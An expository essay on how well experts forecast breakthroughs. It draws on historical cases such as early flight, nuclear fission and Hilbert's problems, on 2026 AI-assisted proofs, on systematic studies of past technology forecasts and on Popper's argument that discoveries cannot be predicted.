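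Wilbur had not really given up predictions. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter dated 1 January 1908, he repeated that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He also recalled that two years earlier three aviation enthusiasts in France had expected someone there to surpass the Wrights within three months. Their forecast was much too early. But twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre near Paris. Wilbur could have replied that Farman's aeroplane had no proper sideways control and skidded round the turn, and that French builders improved quickly only after he showed them his own machine that summer. Even so, his five-year forecast was probably too long, although he already knew the solution.

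### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* printed the remark the next day. Rutherford had good reason to say this, because physicists then changed nuclei by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed. The process used far more energy than it released, and nobody has ever obtained useful power that way.

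The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read about the speech and found it annoying. By his own later account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way round the difficulty. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could strike other nuclei and keep the reaction going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. Szilard may have embellished the story, but he did describe a chain reaction in a British patent application in 1934.

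Szilard did not know which element would work. After years of looking, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, on 21 December 1938 to say there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the nucleus had split. Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

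Physicists had the idea of a chain reaction early but had not yet found an element that could sustain one. They could have found it sooner. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but neither she nor anyone else followed this up.

H. G. Wells came closer than the physicists in a 1914 novel where a scientist finds the key to atomic energy in 1933. This was a lucky guess, since Wells had no grounds for choosing that year. Fermi's forecast was better founded. Szilard recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". The phrase alone would have sounded like a dismissal, but when a colleague asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent.

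### Hilbert's three problems

Forecasts are easier to compare with outcomes in mathematics, because a proof either exists or does not. The best-known example is a lecture in Göttingen around 1920, in which David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, is supposed to have predicted when three famous problems would be solved. The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience, and Constance Reid told it in her 1970 biography of Hilbert.

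Hilbert expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in his lifetime. He thought the youngest people in the hall might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But he said that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

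The three problems were solved in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted. Rodion Kuzmin solved the one Hilbert expected to take longest in 1930, using a method that Alexander Gelfond had published the year before. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's theorem in 1994, when a twenty-year-old from Hilbert's audience would have been 94, so that guess was not bad. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in 2026, 83 years after Hilbert's death.

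Someone ordering three problems at random would get them exactly backwards one time in six, so a perfect reversal is weak evidence that experts do worse than chance. The errors probably came from judging by recent progress. In 1914 G. H. Hardy had proved that infinitely many of the points the Riemann hypothesis concerns lie where Riemann thought they all did, while nobody had any method for the problem about 2 to the power √2. Yet that problem was solved in about ten years, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved a century later.

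Visible progress was a better guide to when Fermat's Last Theorem would be proved. In *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime*, Gasarch (2022) recalls asking the number theorist Larry Washington in 1989 when that would happen. Washington correctly said within ten years. He had good grounds, because Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from another conjecture that number theorists already had tools to attack. On the Riemann hypothesis, Washington told Gasarch, who is about ten years younger, "In your lifetime but not in mine." Both men were in good health in 2022, four years before the hypothesis was proved, so the proof probably came sooner than Washington forecast.

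### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It implies that a simple formula estimates the number of primes up to any number n with an error not much bigger than the square root of n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares this to the error one would expect if primes were chosen at random.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers ran it through several independent checking programs and certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

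Several forecasts from before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are still available. The Metaculus page *When will the Collatz Conjecture be resolved?* (converse, 2019) also shows the site's November 2025 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports later Metaculus figures in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, by the journalist Kai Williams (2026), reports what other people expected.

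| Recorded | Forecaster | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 65 people on Metaculus | Median April 2044; one chance in four before mid-June 2030; one in four after February 2075 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | The 2040s |
| 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | Perhaps 2050, with help from AI |
| 2026 | Superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting contests) | 10 percent that any further Millennium problem, a list that includes this one, would fall by the end of the year |
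| Just before the proof | Metaculus | About 2035 |

All of these forecasts look far too late, but those that gave probabilities were less wrong than their headline dates. In November 2025 the Metaculus forecasters gave a proof about a 25 percent chance of arriving within four and a half years. Spread evenly, that is between 5 and 6 percent a year, so they considered a proof in 2026 unlikely but quite possible. The superforecasters' 10 percent was not a bad forecast either. Mowshowitz adds that many people on Metaculus do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the last figure of 2035 was probably later than they believed by then. Claude made a worse forecast than any of them. When someone asked it for the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

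In March 2026 Tao had said that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. This was a reasonable account of the core obstacle, but it didn't indicate how long the search would take. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described a problem so intimidating that hardly any mathematician worked on it directly. That made the past a poor guide, because a problem that people avoid can stay open for decades without anyone learning much about how hard it is, and an AI system can try it without risking a career.

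The method that led to the proof was found very late. Mathematicians had long known Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system, but it depends on counting repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent in ordinary whole numbers. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a related result, to the full proof on 16 November. He and Claude found a substitute for the repeated roots in those 41 days. AI had also proved a weaker form of the hypothesis by then. The night before the news broke, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away, and he cited the weaker result as a reason not to be sure. He gave no date, but his uncertainty was better judged than the forecasts in the table.

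### What counts as solved?

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by certain years. Forecasters have to read even a question about mathematics carefully, since this one counts substantial help as well as a solution. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median of about 20 percent for 2030 in both groups. One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, said 40 percent for 2030 but 2 percent for 2027.

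Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mayland's 2 percent may still earn an excellent score, because the question followed the institute's rules and, as he had noticed, the institute does not recognise a solution until two years after publication. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a similar condition, since it requires publication in a journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Some of the gap between forecasts like these and the event comes from the rules on publication and recognition.

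Mayland gave more weight than most to a remark by Demis Hassabis, who said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival solved one about two months after that. Mayland admitted he had to judge whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. In this case Hassabis, who had a stake in the outcome, gave a much better date than the panel did, but it is far from settled whether his hope of ending all disease within about a decade will be met.

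### Two surprises about computation

In October 2026 AI also settled two central questions in theoretical computer science. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the specialist Dana Moshkovitz considers its construction completely new. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time, meaning that each additional variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the solution had been within human reach.

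Experts had disagreed about the Unique Games Conjecture. Years before the proof, Boaz Barak's *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* compared how natural the world would look if the conjecture were true and if it were false. In 2019 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his own probability estimates for other claims, giving 70 percent to the Exponential Time Hypothesis and 25 percent to its stronger version. Both hypotheses turned out to be false. He also gave 95 percent to the claim that a certain kind of randomness adds nothing to computers with very little memory, and another of OpenAI's October proofs implies that this is true. He was on the right side for two of the three claims and on the wrong side for the one he put at 70 percent, which is a good record.

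These estimates are about how a question will be resolved, and experts can be good at predicting that without knowing when it will happen. The P versus NP question asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In Gasarch's polls, reported in *Guess Which Way?* (2024), the share of researchers who believe the answer is no rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019, but a proof did not seem any closer.

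Some forecasts for P versus NP, which is still open, have proved too early. Of the 79 people who gave Gasarch (2002) a direct answer about timing, 17 expected a resolution before 2020. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports that *New Scientist* used a small set of solved conjectures in 2010 to put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50 percent. The lack of a solution by then proves little about that estimate, which gave the problem about even odds of staying open.

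### If nobody can see a path

Someone who does not know the solution cannot say how many steps remain, so the wait could be much shorter or longer than it looks. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson wrote that he was unsure whether the wait would be decades, centuries or millennia. People often respond to the same ignorance by predicting a late date, assuming that if they cannot see a path, the goal must be far away.

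The strength of that reasoning depends on how long before a breakthrough the path to it usually appears, and that interval varied widely in the cases here.

| Breakthrough | What opened the path | Goal reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Linked rudder and wing control, autumn 1902 | December 1903 | About 14 months |
| Nuclear reactor | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | December 1942 | 4 years |
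| Fermat's last theorem | Ribet's result, 1986 | 1994 | 8 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | Related AI result, 6 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 41 days |

Choosing the event that opened the path takes hindsight, and someone who chose Szilard's idea instead of fission would get a gap of nine years for the reactor. The length of the gap affects how much a forecaster can infer from not seeing a path. Suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough is equally likely to come in each of the next fifty years, so the chance within ten years is 20 percent. If the path always appears two years before the breakthrough and none is visible yet, the forecaster can rule out the next two years, and the chance within ten years falls only to about 17 percent. If it always appears eight years before, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

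The lack of a known path to a solution is therefore weak evidence that a breakthrough is far off in mathematics, where a new idea can become a checked proof in weeks. It is much stronger evidence in medicine, because human trials take years. Even imatinib, an unusually successful leukaemia drug, spent three years in them, so a cure that nobody has yet given to a patient will almost certainly not be on sale next year. But the lack of a path is little help in predicting whether a cure will arrive in the year after trials could have finished.

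A visible path does not guarantee a short wait either. Fusion researchers have had one for seventy years.

### Remembered surprises and forgotten doubts

A sceptic can fairly object that all these stories survive because someone was wrong. Anyone who said in 1850, 1860 or 1870 that powered flight would not come within ten years was right, but people don't quote those predictions. Someone who predicted each January from 1860 that the Riemann hypothesis would stay unsolved that year would have been right 166 times in a row. The unsourced Kelvin quotation shows that collectors of bad predictions also accept weaker evidence when a quotation is memorable.

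The objection is correct that famous examples can't show how often breakthroughs come sooner than expected. A list drawn up in advance is a fairer test. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the first 25 years, and then two more were solved within eleven weeks of each other in 2026. Someone who checked the list in 2025 would have concluded that such problems are almost never solved.

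The hundreds of mathematical results of autumn 2026 also do not count as hundreds of separate surprises, because they had a common cause. Forecasters who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics were bound to predict nearly all of them too late. Many forecasts could likewise be too early if they relied on a technology that then disappointed.

But the stories do disprove the stronger claim that experts who see no way forward can safely rule out an early breakthrough. One counterexample is enough, and Rutherford and Wilbur Wright were about as expert as anyone could be. They also had sound reasons for their doubts. Rutherford understood why protons would not work, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would work either.

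People can also overcorrect after a surprise. In the week after the Riemann proof, the implied chance on a betting market that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent. The proof was about prime numbers, so the traders had changed their minds about AI rather than P versus NP. Mowshowitz thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

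## What do systematic checks of old technology forecasts show?

Checking every item in a collection of old forecasts avoids the bias that comes from picking famous examples. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for predictions made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the subject of the prediction made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

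Few researchers have repeated the exercise, and their rules differ so much that the success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14 to 76 percent.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45 percent were accurate.

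About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright attributes this to computing and communication equipment having already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and continuing to do so.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the items that the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The lowest-rated items included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

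Kahn and Wiener also gave a rare hint of how confident they were. They wrote that one could find responsible opinion supporting each innovation's "great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. His reading is supported by a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of between about 17 and 83 percent. This implies that they gave each item on the main list a chance above 83 percent, but fewer than half came true.

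Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even if "great likelihood" meant only 65 to 90 percent, which Muehlhauser considers possible. In their defense, their book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future.

It is harder to say whether 45 percent is a good score. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so we can't tell which ones were obvious at the time. The judges also disagreed widely about how many had happened. They mostly agreed on satellite broadcasting but split over "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

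### Hundreds of dated forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts that used quantitative methods did better than the rest, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

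Open Philanthropy then paid the same company to study forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 of them from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND. The company's analysts could determine the outcomes of only 435. Mullins left out 12 of these because their errors were extreme, and 36 percent of the remaining 423 were on time by the 30 percent rule. The table shows the five methods with more than a few forecasts.

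| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened on time | Average timing of events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (17%) | 6.3 years sooner than predicted |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (31%) | 0.8 years sooner |
| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (38%) | 1.4 years sooner |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (42%) | 0.4 years sooner |
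| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (49%) | 0.6 years later |

Expert opinion does worst in the table, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's 1964 Delphi survey. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, and about half of those forecasts were UN projections of urban and rural population. Predicting when inventions will arrive is much harder than extending a population curve, so the table does not show that one method beats another on the same question.

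Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would get the timing right 21 percent of the time. The test cannot support this, because Mullins tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing. Mullins treated a negative result as proof that the method was better, even though expert opinion scored below the guess.

Mullins overestimated how often random guesses would be right, because the calculation assumed that every event would happen at some point in a 59-year period. Only a third of the experts' events happened at all. Someone guessing dates for those events would have been right perhaps 7 to 10 percent of the time, so the experts' 17 percent may reflect some real knowledge, but ten successes are weak evidence. Open Philanthropy's reviewer also found the comparison with guessing unconvincing.

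Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. Forecasts succeeded 34 percent of the time at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years, and 37 percent beyond that. The 30 percent rule makes this result less encouraging, because it allows a bigger error for a longer forecast. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, but a thirty-year forecast only to within nine.

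### Is "whether" easier than "when"?

In Mullins's sample, 56 percent of the predicted events had happened, but only 36 percent had happened on time. So more than a third of the events that did happen missed even the generous window that counted as on time.

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. They based the conclusion about experts on the number of forecast events that came true, which was highest for expert forecasts. The long-range sample supports their conclusion about quantitative methods but not the one about experts, who had the lowest share of events that happened. The 1964 survey may have asked about harder things, but RAND had invited its participants to name breakthroughs they thought feasible within fifty years, and after 54 years most of the events in the sample had not happened.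 The experts had therefore often misjudged what was feasible as well as how long it would take.

### Early, late or never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins reports the same for long-range forecasts. Both findings conflict with the common belief that forecasters are nearly always too hopeful.

But Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. Suppose two people in 1964 each predicted a different breakthrough for 1984. One breakthrough came in 1978, so its forecaster was too cautious by six years. The other had still not happened by 2018, so its forecaster was too hopeful by at least 34 years. Only the cautious forecast counts towards the average error, because the other event has no date.

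This omission makes the experts look too pessimistic, because the 19 events that happened came about six years sooner than predicted. But 39 other events had not happened. Even if all 19 had come early, overly hopeful forecasts would still outnumber overly cautious ones by two to one.

Some forecasts may also seem too cautious because the analysts misread them. One forecast in the RAND survey was that the military would have a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, yet the bazooka dates from 1942. The analysts suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts. Five of the 12 extreme errors that Mullins left out concerned events that, according to the analysts, had happened before anyone predicted them.

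Across all methods, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no date of arrival. Not all of these were failed forecasts of an invention, since many of the forecasts concerned quantities such as population or economic output. Mullins took the statistical tests from the company's earlier work, so the balance that Fye and colleagues found may have the same gap. Errors in both directions seem about equally common among events that eventually happen, but among inventions that experts in 1964 expected by the end of the century, the most common error was predicting something that has not arrived.

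### A success rate depends on the rule

The highest success rate is for forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right, and the average score was 0.76. Fye and colleagues had found a success rate of 14 percent for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead.

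Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world was selling the technology, had put it into use, even experimentally, or had built and tested a complete system. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020 and it appeared in 2005, they would count the forecast as true, but it would fail the 30 percent rule because the weapon came too soon. Their score therefore shows that the forecasters were good at naming technologies that would exist within about 25 years, but not that they could predict when those technologies would arrive.

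The forecasters also had an easier subject than RAND's experts did. The list includes laser-guided tank shells, unmanned scout vehicles and precision mortar rounds, which mostly combined kinds of technology that engineers already had in the 1990s. Some forecasters predicted that a weapon, such as an electromagnetic gun on a ground or air vehicle, would *not* be available by 2020. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, so both had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. They admit that they did not count the important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, which is a serious gap.

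They found that information technology was easier to forecast. The average score was 0.87 for sensing, electronic warfare and command systems, but 0.65 for vehicles, armour and weapons. Weapons that fire at a visible target scored only 0.50. The gap between the two groups would rarely arise by chance, and Albright found the same pattern with different forecasters, judges and decades.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

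Japan has the longest series of expert forecasts with dates. Since 1971, about every five years, the government has run a Delphi survey that asks experts when they expect each of several hundred developments in science and technology. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the series, and panels later check whether the developments have happened. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) gives the results for the first five surveys, each assessed about twenty years later.

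The success rate is about 70 percent, but only if topics that were partly realised count as successes. In the first survey, 28 percent of topics were fully realised and 36 percent partly. In the fifth survey, from 1991, 10 percent were fully realised and 58 percent partly, so its success rate is 68 percent if partly realised topics are included and 10 percent if they are not.

Full successes may have fallen because the later surveys covered harder problems. NISTEP notes that the early surveys concentrated on technologies with a clear use in society, and that later ones gradually included more topics on the fundamentals of science. If this explains the fall, it is some evidence that forecast dates are less accurate for science that is not yet understood. But the share of topics not realised at all was highest for the first survey, at 36 percent, compared with 32 percent for the fifth. The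 panels may just have become more willing to call a topic partly realised.

The percentages are weak evidence that the dates were accurate, since a topic could count as realised even if it came ten years late. The choice of topics may also have made the first survey look more accurate than it was. For an early check, officials assessed 530 of its 644 topics, mainly those that the experts had expected before 1991. NISTEP's description suggests that they also included topics with later dates that had already come true. Lehmann's simulation showed that including such topics inflates the success rate.

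Experts in the fifth survey expected effective prevention of Alzheimer's disease in 2011, an explanation of how ageing works in 2013, a permanently staffed moon base in 2015, and a room-temperature superconductor in 2017. None of these arrived on time. They are some of the boldest forecasts from a long list, but the experts gave these dates when asked for a forecast and had no campaign to promote. The American target of 2025 for Alzheimer's disease was 14 years later than the date Japanese experts gave in 1991.

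Asking the experts again does not solve this problem. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, compares experts' answers in the tenth survey before and after they saw the group's results. The answers moved closer together, especially on dates, and for about a fifth of the topics the expected date moved two or three years later. The later dates may have been more accurate, but agreement alone is not evidence of that. If nobody knows the cause of a disease, a second round shows the experts each other's guesses but gives them no new information about the disease.

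A much smaller American Delphi survey has a better record. Kott and Perconti report that in 1981 a panel predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Coin tosses would get about nine right on average, and would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

### Extending a trend and needing new science

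These studies give some support to the idea that forecasts do worse when they depend on unknown science. Forecasts about computing did best in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's. In Mullins's sample, 19 of the 28 forecasts from a NASA document that extended measured trends in space technology were right, compared with 11 of the 61 from the RAND survey.

The comparison is indirect, however, because none of these researchers sorted the forecasts by how well people understood the problem at the time. The forecasts outside computing failed for different reasons. Human hibernation needed a discovery that nobody has made. Excavation with nuclear explosives needed no new discovery, since the United States had already blasted a huge crater in Nevada with a buried bomb in 1962, but the fallout made it unacceptable. Automated grocery stores are a milder example. They were technically feasible,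 the economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), "but we don't want them".

Kay also shows why "extend the trend" is not a safe rule. Someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened by the 1990s. Only in electronics would the forecast have been too low. Albright is right that the computing trend was visible in 1967, but so were the trends that were about to slow down. The futurist Alvin Toffler, for instance, pointed out that the top speed of travel had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 4,000 soon afterwards, and invited readers to extend the trend. Most passengers today still fly at well under 800. (A later section deals with how to extend a trend and how much uncertainty to attach to it.)

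Trends can also mislead people about medicine. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to the programmer Dan Luu, the rise at the time was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up, which is little evidence of how long people can live. Kurzweil's date depended on breakthroughs against ageing, and the trend gave no indication of when those would come.

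### The dispute over famous futurists

Luu and Holden Karnofsky disagree about how accurate futurists have been. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considered whether futurists' poor reputation is a good reason to ignore long-range forecasts, including those about advanced AI. For this work, the research group Arb collected predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using only their essays, interviews and other non-fiction. The table gives the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

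| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky judged Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and the group "fine" overall. The difficulty of the predictions mattered as much as the percentage that came true. Arb rated 21 of Asimov's clearly right or wrong predictions as difficult, and Asimov got ten of them right. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

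Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy. Patrick Dixon did best among those precise enough to score, with 10 percent of his predictions right. Kurzweil got 7 percent right and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Kurzweil's supporters had claimed 86 percent for him. Luu graded the list they cited and accepted four of the 59 predictions, most of them safe, such as the prediction that the economy would not collapse.

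Luu also thinks Karnofsky's percentages are too high because they leave out near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. Arb had marked some statements as clearly right although they said only that something "may well" happen, and one was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. These criticisms are fair, but treating the doubtful cases as strictly as possible lowers each writer's result by less than 10 percentage points (last column of the table). Removing statements that were never predictions could lower the results further.

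At least one of Arb's errors counted against the writers. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Yuri Gagarin flew in space twelve years later, yet Arb marked the prediction as wrong, as a reader of Karnofsky's essay complained. Machine scoring does not settle such cases either. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used an OpenAI model to grade some of Asimov's predictions, and the model gave the same mark as Arb on seven out of ten.

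Karnofsky's figures differ from Luu's mostly because they chose different people to assess. Kurzweil is the only futurist both discuss, and they agree about him more than their percentages suggest, since both think he expected too much too soon. Volunteers graded the predictions he made in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or nearly true as false or nearly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects to how Karnofsky summarised these grades and, after averaging them for each prediction, counts only three of 105 as true.

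Luu thinks people who know a field in depth make better forecasts. Luu's examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. The claim is plausible, but Luu admits choosing these forecasters from memory because they had done well. They also worked in computing, the easiest field to forecast in the larger studies. Wise, who did not choose forecasters by their success, found that special expertise made no difference.

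Very little of this evidence concerns dated breakthroughs. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Across all three writers, only 25 predictions were about technology, difficult for their time and clearly dated. Eleven were right, seven were wrong, and seven were ambiguous or near misses.

### How much can old forecasts teach?

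After searching for old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could learn much from them, partly because of vague wording and missing probabilities. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. For example, one 1967 forecast was of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but one counted only people aged 15 and over, and the two figures differed substantially.

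Another problem is that the forecasters may not have tried hard to be accurate. Open Philanthropy's review found no sign that the people behind the best-known exercises had ever gone back to check their forecasts, and they had little to lose by being wrong. Their record therefore doesn't show that careful people cannot do better.

The studies also don't show which methods work, because no one assigned forecasters to methods at random. Mullins tried to predict a forecast's error from its method, field, horizon and origin, but found no combination that predicted the error well enough to use.

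These objections apply most strongly to the overall success rates. They apply less to comparisons within one study, because the same judges applied the same rule to every field. The finding that computing forecasts came true more often than forecasts in other fields is therefore better supported than any claim that forecasters are right 45 or 76 percent of the time.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts to give probabilities for precisely defined events up to 25 years away. But his questions were about politics and economics, and when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser's ideal is experiments that test several forecasting methods on many precise long-range questions, but even the shortest would take ten years to produce a result. Open Philanthropy decided to put probabilities on its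 own long-range forecasts and wait to see how accurate they are.

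## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

Old forecasts of inventions may have done badly because the forecasters lacked skill or didn't try very hard, in which case better forecasters could improve on them. Several philosophers offer a more basic explanation, arguing that nobody can predict a discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. If this argument also applies to dates, even a forecaster with an excellent record can only be guessing when they say a cure will arrive by 2040.

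### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known version of the claim in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. His target was the belief that history follows laws from which one can foresee its course, which he called historicism. In the preface he wrote that his earlier arguments had only shown historicism to be a poor method, but that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof:

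1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Whether breakthroughs can be forecast depends on step 2 of Popper's argument, the claim that we cannot scientifically predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. His reason was that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. To know in 1900 what their successors would know about the atom in 1930, physicists would have had to do those thirty years of experiments and reasoning themselves. If they had somehow finished early, they would simply have discovered quantum mechanics sooner.

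Popper accepted some kinds of prediction, such as an economist's account of what will happen under certain conditions. He was arguing against historicists, who claimed to know where history was bound to go. Marx's defenders can reply that he described tendencies that were not inevitable, an objection that Mises Wire mentions and sets aside. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2045 claims much less than a historicist does.

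### The wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it.

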